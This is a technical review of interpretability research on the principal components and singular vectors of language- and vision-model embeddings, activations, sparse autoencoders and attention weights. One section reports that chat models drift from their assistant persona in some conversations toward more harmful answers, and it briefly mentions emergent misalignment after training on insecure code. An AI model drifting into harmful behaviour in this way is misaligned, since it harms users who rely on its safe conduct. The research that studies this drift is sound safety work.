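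### Words scored on scales of meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the Evaluation, Potency and Activity dimensions from psychology also appear in embedding matrices. For human data, they used an online survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale. They analyzed the 301 words that are single tokens in the models and 28 of the scales, dropping scales that nearly duplicated others, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few usable antonyms.

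For each scale f, they took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between their embeddings:

d_f = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the embeddings of the two words in a pair, such as "good" and "bad". A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its embedding and d_f. In Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

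The relations between scales matched people's ratings better than the individual scores did. In the survey, words that people rate as kind also tend to get high ratings for other pleasant qualities, so many scales correlate with one another. The pattern of these correlations in the 12-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with the pattern in the survey, and at 0.73 using the whole vocabulary instead of the 301 words. The cosines between the scale directions, which don't depend on any list of rated words, correlated at 0.76 with the survey pattern.

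PCA on the table of 301 words by 28 scores gave three components that together held between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the scales were unrelated, each component would hold 3.6%. By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, sampling noise with only 301 words could raise the top three components' share to about 18%, still far below the observed share.

| Component | Human ratings | Gemma 3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
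| 1 | Bad–good and sick–healthy | Bad–good |
| 2 | From "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army" | From "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery" |
| 3 | From "chair" and "box" to "tornado" and "puppies" | From "calm" and "slow" to "rapid" and "danger" |

The first component is clearly Evaluation in both the survey and the models, and the third is roughly Activity. The second resembles Potency in the survey, but Kozlowski and colleagues describe the models' version as closer to "vibrancy" because its strongest scales are blank–colourful and bland–savoury.

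This PCA describes the scores on 28 chosen scales, not the embedding matrix as a whole. In a 2,000-dimensional space with equal variance in every direction, 28 directions would hold at most 1.4% of the variance. The choice of scales also affects which component comes first. If k scales all correlate with one another at r, they produce a component with eigenvalue 1 + (k − 1)r, so at r = 0.5, ten scales give 5.5 and four give 2.5. Potency might have come first if many of the scales had been about size and strength. The result is good evidence that these distinctions relate to one another in embeddings much as they do for people, but it doesn't show that the good–bad distinction is a dominant mode of the embedding matrix.

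Whitening the space beforehand reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlaps between scale directions carry meaning, and that forcing the directions apart distorts that meaning. This is plausible, but whitening also amplifies directions with very little variance, and noise in those directions could lower the correlation too.

They also tested whether moving a word along one scale changed the models' answers about another. They shifted the word's embedding along the first scale by 35% of the embedding's length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms from the second scale fitted the word better. Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scale directions was higher. For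 the most closely aligned scales, they averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and less in the larger ones. A shift of size c along one direction necessarily changes the projection on another by c times their cosine, and in this experiment the models' answers changed along with the projections.

### Scripts, spellings and punctuation

An SVD of a whole matrix gives very different results. Miyashita factorised three unembedding matrices, which cover the whole vocabulary, including word fragments, symbols and words from dozens of languages.

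| Model | Strongest mode | Other modes among the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Punctuation and words such as "and" and "the" | Chinese characters, numbers, software terms, category nouns such as "Colours" and "Batteries" |
| Gemma-2-2B | English words spelled with the old long s | French plural adjectives, place names in several scripts, adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not described | Korean characters in several modes, mixtures of unrelated languages and topics in most others |

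Some of these modes, such as the software terms, are loosely semantic, but many others reflect the tokens' script, spelling or grammatical role. The 27th mode of GPT-OSS-120B combines "auditor" with the fragments "evangel", "imperson", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that it encodes authority and its subversion. This label relies heavily on interpretation, so it should be tested on tokens that were not used to choose it.

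Several modes of the Qwen model also contain vocabulary that Miyashita considered unfit to print. Miyashita lists none of the words, so readers can't judge how serious the problem is. These modes appear both in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and in the version that its developers trained further to follow instructions, which suggests that the later training left them largely in place. In Gemma, the later training changed almost nothing in the 30 strongest modes, while in Qwen some modes of brackets became modes of words from several languages.

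Miyashita infers from the position of these modes that the tokens were common in the training text. This doesn't follow, because each token counts once, however common it is. A mode becomes strong when many rows share a direction or when the rows are long. Rare tokens can also share a direction, since training does little to separate them, and Miyashita gives this explanation for a large cluster of Qwen tokens with nearly identical scores. The long-s words in Gemma have an average pairwise cosine of 0.88, which could mean that old books made up much of the training text, or that these tokens appeared too rarely for the model to distinguish them. Comparing the tokens with their frequency in a public corpus would help decide between these explanations.

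This is all consistent with the taxonomies that Nava and Wyart found in Gemma's unembedding vectors. They factorised the vectors of 15 related nouns at a time, and a distinction such as animal versus plant can dominate a set that small but be a minor pattern across a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

### One direction with most of the variance

The first mode is much more dominant in middle-layer activations than in either of these matrices, because of massive activations. Delisle and Tan ran ten language models on Wikipedia articles and found that PC1 held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance.

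If a fraction p of the tokens lies at distance D from the others, the contrast between the two groups contributes

p(1 − p)D²

to the variance. In the texts that Delisle and Tan used, about 1.3% of tokens are the first of their sequence. If only those tokens had massive activations, they would need to lie about 50 times as far away as the typical spread of the other tokens to give PC1 a share of 97%.

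The dominant direction appears during training and only at certain depths. In the small model Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth. Its share stays near 90% for several layers, then falls, and the normalisation step before the unembedding reduces it to 6%. In copies of the model with random weights, PC1 never accounts for more than about 5%.

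PC1 carries almost no information about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, its correlation with vector length is above 0.999. Delisle and Tan also trained linear classifiers on four tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. With PC1 as their only input, the classifiers averaged 38 to 40% accuracy, compared with 79 to 86% with the full activations. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

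Even so, the models depend on PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate along PC1 with an average and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In one test they used the average coordinate over all tokens, which they call deleting PC1. In the other they used the average over tokens at the same position in the text.

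| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, no first or special tokens | Loss, unedited | Loss, overall mean | Loss, positional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

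In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting PC1 raises the loss from 2.600 to 4.610 nats (natural-log units), which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 7.4% to 1.0%. Deleting a random direction has no visible effect. Replacing PC1's value with its mean at each position, which is the same for every text, leaves the loss at 2.600. The model's predictions therefore depend on PC1 having a large value at the first position, but not on how that value varies between texts. Earlier research connects PC1 to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning.

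In Qwen-2.5-7B, where dropping the first tokens barely reduces PC1's share, the positional mean undoes only about two thirds of the damage. This is probably because the model's massive activations also occur at other positions, which differ from text to text, so an average over texts gives the wrong value almost everywhere. Very long vectors make up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, close to the share of first tokens, but 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, which supports this explanation. The remaining damage therefore doesn't show that PC1 carries meaning in Qwen. A fairer test would keep the large values at the tokens that have them and swap only their exact sizes between texts.

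Intervening in an earlier layer helps locate where the models use this direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the PC1 component from the output of one early block raises the loss to 10.910. Restoring the correct PC1 value in the middle of the network reduces the loss only to 10.819, so the damage has happened by then. In Qwen, the same restoration doesn't help at all.

After PC1 is removed, the next 64 principal components account for only 31% of the remaining variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 46% in GPT-2. Most of what these activations encode about the text is therefore spread over hundreds of weaker modes.

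The effect also occurs outside language models. In DINOv2, an image transformer, PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance of the activations for image patches. In versions of the model with registers, which are extra tokens without image content, PC1's share falls to about 4%.

### How PC1 misleads sparse autoencoders

PC1 also distorts sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which should be a way around the limits of PCA. Among the models that Delisle and Tan tested, Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest error, with 33% of the variance outside PC1 left unexplained. In the other models, the SAEs left 11 to 28% of that variance unexplained, although their error was 7% or less by the usual score.

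PC1 also affects which SAE features look important. Researchers often rank features by how much removing each one from the reconstruction raises the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this measure had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

This is because an SAE can build one strong direction out of different features in each run. Suppose two features each lie at 80 degrees to PC1, tilted to opposite sides. When both are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and their sum points along PC1. Each contributes little in that direction, so both need large activations to reproduce the signal. Removing one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and the squared error is about eight times the squared size of the original signal. The feature then appears very important, although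 it corresponds to nothing in the model.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each of their SAEs contains between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recur between runs. To check the explanation, they removed only the parts of the top 50 features that are perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this caused 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the features entirely.

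Subtracting PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards removes most of the instability in the top-ranked features. In the affected models, 4 to 39.5% of the top 50 features recur in another run without this correction, and 73 to 99.5% recur with it. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, had highly reproducible top features even without the correction. Across the whole dictionary, only 44 to 68% of features recur after the correction, so PC1 explains the instability of the top-ranked features but not of SAEs in general.

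### Directions that are active on most tokens

SAE features normally respond to a small fraction of tokens, but some respond to 10 to 50% of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) show in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these dense latents reflect directions in the model's activations, not a fault of the training method as researchers had suspected. They removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest, which learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing an equally large set of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

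A feature active on a fraction p of tokens with size a has variance a²p(1 − p). At equal size, a feature active on 30% of tokens therefore has about 200 times the variance of one active on 0.1%. This is one reason to expect the strong modes of ordinary text to reflect what the model tracks all the time rather than particular concepts.

The dense latents that Sun and colleagues could identify fit this expectation:

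| What the latents track | Where they occur |
|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | Mostly early layers |
| Distance from the start of the text | All layers |
| Whether the word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, or only has a grammatical function | Early layers |
| The current topic of the passage | Middle layers |
| How uncertain the next-token prediction is | Last layers |
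| The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

Only the current topic is semantic, and it has no fixed meaning. One pair of latents separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers amplified one latent of such a pair and asked another model to judge which of the two the continuation matched. That model rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A direction can therefore be stable and affect the output while the distinction it encodes changes with the context, so no single label for such a mode would be correct.

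Dense latents usually come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because an SAE's activations can't be negative and it needs two latents to cover both halves of a line. One pair in each SAE reconstructs most of PC1. The other dense latents lie largely outside the first five principal components, so the dense latents don't simply span the dominant modes.

Sun and colleagues used principal angles to compare this subspace between layers and found three groups of layers with similar subspaces: the first five, a long stretch in the middle, and the last few. This is evidence of stability across depth within one model, but not across training runs. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be mixtures of sparse features.

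### Averaging over personas

The dominant mode of a language model's activations can be semantic if the analyst averages out most other variation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for the characters a chat model can play. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five different instructions per role. A separate model removed the responses that did not fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining responses, which gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes still identified itself as an AI.

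Averaging over hundreds of responses cancels most of the variation due to individual words and questions. The average excludes the first position of the text because it belongs to the prompt, and subtracting the mean removes anything that all the roles share. The remaining variation has few dimensions, with four components explaining 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

PC1 separates fantastical or dramatic characters, such as the bard and the ghost, from roles that resemble a chat assistant, such as the reviewer and the consultant. The vector for the model's normal behaviour, without any role, lies almost at the assistant end of PC1 but near the middle of the other leading components. The roles' positions along PC1 correlate above 0.92 between any two of the models, but the correlations fall quickly for the weaker modes. For PC2, the correlation is 0.89 between Qwen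 and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. For PC3, it is 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero with Gemma.

The three models' agreement on PC1 is strong evidence that it isn't sampling noise, since separately trained models would not share the same noise. But the models did share the same roles, questions and judge. The set of vectors also included separate ones for full and partial role-play, so distance from the assistant was one of the things the researchers varied. An analysis of 240 character traits instead of roles again gave a PC1 with assistant-like traits, such as "methodical" and "calm", at one end.

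Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version, which suggests that these distinctions mostly come from the original training text. But they ran the base model on responses that the chat version had generated, so part of the similarity may come from the text itself.

For conversations, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis instead of PC1. This axis runs from the average of the fully played roles to the model's normal behaviour. Its cosine with PC1 is above 0.71 in the middle layer, so the two directions may be up to 45 degrees apart. They recommend the axis over PC1 because PC1 may not capture the same contrast in every model.

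They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about coding and writing, the activations stayed near the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, they moved well away from it in all three models. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next response fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous response (0.10). The position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on where the conversation was before. In a separate test, responses further from the assistant end were more often followed by harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

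A different set of personas gives a different first mode. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the personas include ones that refuse, are frustrated, belong to Chinese or Indian culture, or write with emoji or in capitals. The first principal component runs from refusal to frustration, and the third reflects writing style. Further training can change the spectrum even when the personas stay the same. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the persona vectors of a Qwen3 model varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, especially near the output.

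### The population decides the ranking

The choice of personas obviously influences PC1, but choices that seem purely technical can matter just as much. Delisle and Tan measured the share of PC1 in the same layer of Pythia-160M for texts of different lengths.

| Length of each text in tokens | Observed PC1 share | Share predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | – |
| 512 | 67% | 64% |
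| 2,049 | 33% | 31% |

The prediction uses the formula p(1 − p)D² and assumes that every text has the same number of massive activations, whatever its length. Making texts four times as long then divides the proportion p by four, and the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest falls by about the same factor. This assumption explains nearly all of the change.

In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share of the variance similarly depends on a single token, falling from 76.5% with the usual beginning-of-sequence token to 8.8% without it. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, discarding the longest 0.8% of activation vectors reduces PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Testing a model on short texts before fine-tuning and long texts afterwards could therefore make its dominant mode appear to collapse, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Comparisons between models or checkpoints need the same texts, cut to the same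 length, with the same special tokens and the same rule for outliers.

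## Observation: the singular vectors of weight matrices

An analyst can factorise a weight matrix without running the model, and so does not have to choose texts, lengths and special tokens, which can change the modes of activations. The drawback is that a singular value measures how strongly the matrix would amplify a direction, whether or not real inputs contain it.

### What a head's singular vectors mean

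An attention head has one matrix that determines where attention goes and another that determines what information it moves. The query–key matrix W_QᵀW_K produces the attention score between a token with vector x, which receives information, and a token with vector y, which may supply it. Its SVD splits the score into modes:

score = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y = Σ σₖ (x·uₖ)(vₖ·y)

A mode adds to the score when x has a component along uₖ and y has a component along vₖ. For example, uₖ might detect a pronoun and vₖ a person's name. The output–value matrix works on one token at a time. It takes the source token's component along uₖ, multiplies it by σₖ and adds the result along vₖ to the receiving token's residual stream.

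A mode's contribution to the score depends on the tokens as well as on σₖ. If σₖ is 10 and the two tokens' components are 0.1 and 0.2, the mode adds 0.2. If σₖ is 0.5 and the components are 4 and 3, it adds 6.

The SVD has to be applied to the product W_QᵀW_K, because the query and key vectors are partly arbitrary. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) shows this by replacing W_Q with AᵀW_Q and W_K with A⁻¹W_K for any invertible matrix A. This changes the queries and keys but not the product, the scores or the singular vectors. The analysis needs no data, but it still requires choosing whether the matrix includes the learned scales by which each layer multiplies the coordinates of its normalised input. Including them changes the singular vectors.

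### Decoding singular vectors into words

Millidge and Black (2022), cited in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), multiplied the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each vector. In later layers, the tokens in a list often shared a recognizable theme. For instance, one head had separate vectors for fire, ice and animals. The first vector was usually an exception, with only very common or very rare tokens in its list.

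Readers soon pointed out that many of the singular values were nearly equal, so by the gap theorem a small change to the weights could mix the corresponding vectors. Deciding what counted as a cluster was also subjective. Millidge and Black labelled many of the lists by eye. For larger counts they used GPT-3, which tended to find themes in unrelated words.

Their control was a matrix of random numbers, which gave no clusters. This is good evidence that a trained head writes to a meaningful subspace, but not that the singular vectors are special within that subspace. Randomly rotated axes in the same subspace might have produced equally readable lists. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* avoids the problem by comparing whole subspaces between heads, and by projecting the unembedding vectors onto a head's subspace to find its representative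 tokens. Decoding single vectors is still common. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses it to study individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so readable lists can't show whether singular vectors match the features a head uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) therefore built a small model in which they could observe both. It adds one attention head to the autoencoder from "Toy Models of Superposition". Each token is a sum of feature directions, and the model learns these directions and the head's weights together. The loss has two terms, one penalising errors in reconstructing the features and one penalising attention that differs from a chosen target.

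Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then added a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the query–key matrix had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the query feature, and the right singular vector matched the key feature. Both features also became perpendicular to the other 18.

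The result also held for 20 pairs of features in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions. The pairs that required the most attention had the largest singular values. In a smaller run with four pairs, the singular vectors aligned with one pair at a time, starting with the most important, much as in Saxe's linear networks. The first singular vector aligned with its feature by about step 1,500. The second moved until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly became closer to perpendicular to the first. The final alignment held across five random seeds and a wide range of settings, but failed when features were so rare that the chosen pairs hardly ever occurred together.

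### The theorem about whitened features

Franco and colleagues also give a formula for a head that attends to one pair of features, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Put all the query features in the columns of X and all the key features in the columns of Y, and let C_X = XXᵀ and C_Y = YYᵀ. The trained matrix is then

W_QᵀW_K = α (C_X⁻¹x₁)(C_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a constant. It has only one mode, whose singular vectors point along C_X⁻¹x₁ and C_Y⁻¹y₁. Franco and colleagues call these the whitened features, although ordinary whitening would use C_X to the power −½, so this is a stronger correction.

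As a two-dimensional example, let the query features be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Then C_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to x₂ but 37 degrees from x₁. The singular vector is the best detector of x₁ because x₂ can't trigger it, but it isn't the direction that encodes x₁. The two directions coincide when the features spread evenly in all directions, since C_X is then a multiple of the identity matrix.

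Ideally, the score would be 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but no matrix can generally achieve this when there are more features than dimensions. The proof instead defines the target attention using the whitened matrix, which is the least-squares approximation to the ideal, and shows that training recovers only that matrix. The whitened form is a reasonable assumption about what a head should learn, but the theorem doesn't derive it from the ideal target.

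Real features are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated their spread from the directions of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small. The deviation from an even spread had a norm of 10 to 55, depending on the layer. A norm of 10 means that one direction has 11 times the share it would have under an even spread. Their bound on the angle between features and singular vectors applies only when this norm is below about 0.2, so it gives no guarantee for GPT-2 Small.

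They tested this range in the toy model by stretching a fixed set of 20 features along a random direction and training only the head. The mean cosine between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even near the largest distortion found in GPT-2, but a random direction in ten dimensions already has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by C_X improved the match considerably, as the formula predicts, but doing this in a real model requires knowing how its features are distributed.

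### Can perpendicular vectors match several features?

Because the singular vectors on each side of a matrix are perpendicular, they can match several features closely only if those features are themselves nearly perpendicular. How nearly depends on the quality of the match:

| Cosine of each feature with its singular vector | Angle to the singular vector | Smallest possible angle between two such features |
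|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 74° |
| 0.95 | 18° | 54° |
| 0.75 | 41° | 7° |

A mean cosine of 0.75 thus says almost nothing about whether the features are distinct from one another.

In the toy model, the features that matter to the head become perpendicular because overlap increases the reconstruction error and the features are free to move. In the run with 100 features, the 40 that matter to the head take up about 40 of the 50 dimensions, leaving the other 60 to share the remaining ten. This arrangement isn't possible for every head in a language model. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions, so giving each head in just one layer its own perpendicular query features would fill all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Features can be nearly perpendicular within one head, but different heads have to share features or use overlapping ones.

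A head can also have more features to track than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues limited the toy head to five dimensions and gave it between five and ten pairs of features. Each of the most important pairs still had its own singular vector, while the least important ones all shared the vector with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish the features on the shared vector, so it could match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. An SVD of such a head finds most of the important features, but returns the rest as a single mixed mode.

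Using activations as well as weights is one way to relax the restriction to single axes. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare covariances to find low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys interact. They found such subspaces in large language models for semantic categories and for features that bind items together.

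### Sparse attention in Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues could not observe the features of real models directly, so they tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature matches one singular vector, then only a few modes should contribute much to the score. They call this sparsity sparse attention decomposition. Since attention depends on differences between scores, they first subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token.

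In one experiment, Pythia-160M processed a sentence about Simon and Andrew that ends "Simon decided to give a basketball to", where the correct next word is "Andrew". Earlier research had identified which heads help with this task. In most of these heads, the contributions became concentrated in a few modes during training, and typically one to four singular vectors were enough to reach the full relative score. In GPT-2, similarly few singular vectors were enough for most heads over 128 sentences of the same type.

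The count of one to four can make attention look simpler than it is, because contributions can be negative. If four modes contribute 5, 4, −3 and −4, the total is 2 and the first mode alone exceeds it, although all four matter. Franco and colleagues' other measure avoids this problem by comparing the absolute sizes of the contributions:

S = (mean of |cₖ|)² / (mean of cₖ²)

S equals 1 when all n contributions are the same size and 1/n when only one is non-zero. S fell during training, so the contributions became more concentrated. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The concentration therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors and not just on a few large singular values.

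The modes with the *smallest* singular values often made the largest contributions, so an analyst who keeps only the strongest modes of a query–key matrix may discard the ones that determine its attention. The whitening formula may explain this pattern, since C_X⁻¹ gives low weight to directions in which many features overlap. Activations can be large along those directions, so a small singular value may be enough to produce a high score.

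This finding also makes the modes harder to interpret. In the toy model, several features share the mode with the smallest singular value when space runs out. If real heads behave the same way, some of their largest contributions may come from modes that mix features. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions common to many features. The rotation test is good evidence that the singular vectors are special to the computation, but it doesn't show what any of them represents.

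### Several functions in one head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for the modes that matter for particular tasks. They factorised the attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 Small and gave every mode a weight between 0 and 1. They then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while turning off as many modes as possible.

| Task | Modes kept | Accuracy, reduced model | Accuracy, full model | Same prediction as full model |
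|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 9% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3% | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Completing a later year | 5% | – | – | 33% |

A small share of the modes was enough for the pronoun task, but not for reproducing the model's predictions of years. Ahmad and colleagues report that the selected modes preserved the model's behaviour much better than the modes with the largest singular values did.

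They then examined head 9.6, which earlier research had described as copying names. Its first query–key mode responds to the first token of the text. The seventh separates names, with an average score of 3.5, from actions such as "went" and "gave", with an average of −4.4. The 28th gives high scores to names and received the highest weight of the three. Its label, "entity salience", is only approximate, because "and" scored between 2.9 and 3.9, above some repeated names at 2.1. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) likewise found singular vectors for locating positions in a head with a Halloween theme.

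A mode can have an obvious label without being useful for a task. One output mode of GPT-2 Small decodes to "herself", "Her" and "hers", and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of any other gender-related mode Ahmad and colleagues list. But its activation is almost the same in sentences about men (0.755) and women (0.774), so it can't determine which pronoun the model predicts, and the training reduced its weight to nearly zero. A weaker mode with similar tokens has an average activation of −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women, and it kept its full weight.

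To test whether the useful gender modes affect predictions, the researchers replaced the modes' activations with their averages for the opposite gender. They repeated the test with the change in activation multiplied by a constant.

| Multiplier | Predictions changed from "he" to "she" | Predictions changed from "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

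The first row is the most informative because it uses values that occur naturally. The effect is strong in one direction and almost absent in the other, so the modes can't account for the whole choice of pronoun. The perfect results need amplification and are less surprising, because the researchers added the change to the final residual stream, just before the unembedding, along directions they already knew would raise or lower these pronouns' logits. A large enough change along such a direction will alter the prediction whether or not the model normally relies on that direction.

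### Vision transformers and CLIP

In image models, an analyst can see what each side of a query–key mode responds to. Pan and colleagues factorised the query–key matrices of 16 vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. For each mode, they found the images with the highest scores and highlighted the patches that matched each singular vector. Modes in early layers mostly reflected colour, texture or position. In later layers of DINO, a model trained without labels, one mode linked animal faces to eyes, noses and mouths, and another linked a fish held in someone's hand to the person.

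The cosine between the left and right singular vectors shows whether a mode links similar patches or different ones. It was high in early layers and generally fell with depth, though in several models it rose again near the end. The researchers weighted the average cosine by the singular values, assuming that stronger modes have more influence. The Pythia results make this assumption doubtful. But a separate test on 2,001 images, which measured attention directly, gave broadly the same trend. Early layers attended mostly within an object, and later layers attended more to the background and other objects.

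*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studied the output–value matrices of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. Because of this shared space, each singular vector could be described as a weighted sum of phrases from a dictionary, without using any images. In the last layers, one vector corresponded to shades of red and another to winter. A third combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests it represents pairs.

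The phrases closest to a singular vector form a coherent list but reconstruct the vector poorly, while phrases chosen only for reconstruction are often unrelated to each other, so Gentile and colleagues' method rewards both accurate reconstruction and similarity among the phrases. A language model rated the resulting lists as coherent, but this is partly circular because the method selects for coherence. Even 50 phrases didn't fully reconstruct every vector, but replacing the last layer's vectors with their reconstructions barely reduced the analyzed model's accuracy on several image datasets.

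An editing experiment gives better evidence that the labels are useful. CLIP tends to confuse land birds and water birds when the background doesn't match the bird's habitat. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds. They then set the singular values of those vectors to zero.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
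|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from their activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Although the labels came from the weights and a dictionary, they identified vectors whose removal improved the model. Removing random vectors made it slightly worse. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on separating the modes within a head, since removing whole heads worked nearly as well.

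## Experiments that change the training data, the seed or the sample

Most of the modes described so far come from a single trained model. Researchers can test their stability by changing the training data, the random seed or the sample of text and recomputing the modes. The clearest such result concerns the months of the year.

### Deleting the co-occurrences between months

In theory, the circle of months comes from how often pairs of months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed this information from the co-occurrence matrix M* of English Wikipedia, which covers 25,000 words. They set every month–month entry to zero, the value it would have if the months occurred independently, and then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the edited matrix. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the original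 month–month entries.

The result depends on using fewer dimensions than words. Summing all 25,000 modes would reproduce the edited matrix exactly, including the zeros. The 1,000 strongest modes mostly describe patterns that many words share. One such pattern is the time of year, and seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to place the months relative to one another.

The spectral gap explains why this works. Suppose N words have preferred times of year spread evenly over the calendar, and the co-occurrence of any two words depends only on how far apart their times are. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes, and the gaps between them, then grow in proportion to N. The deletion always changes the same 144 entries, so its size stays fixed. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, it can therefore rotate the seasonal modes by at most an angle proportional to 1/N.

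A simplified case shows how few words it takes. Let the entry for two words Δ months apart be c·cos(2πΔ/12), and add H other seasonal words to the twelve months. After the deletion, the once-a-year wave has some amplitude b on the months and a on the other words. With the eigenvalue λ in units of c/2, the two amplitudes satisfy

λb = Ha and λa = Ha + 12b

so λ = H/2 + √(H²/4 + 12H) and b/a = H/λ.

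| Other seasonal words | Eigenvalue before | Eigenvalue after | Amplitude on months relative to other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 22 | 17.0 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 112 | 110.8 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,012 | 1,011.9 | 0.99 |

With ten other words, the circle of months is smaller but still perfectly round. With none, it disappears.

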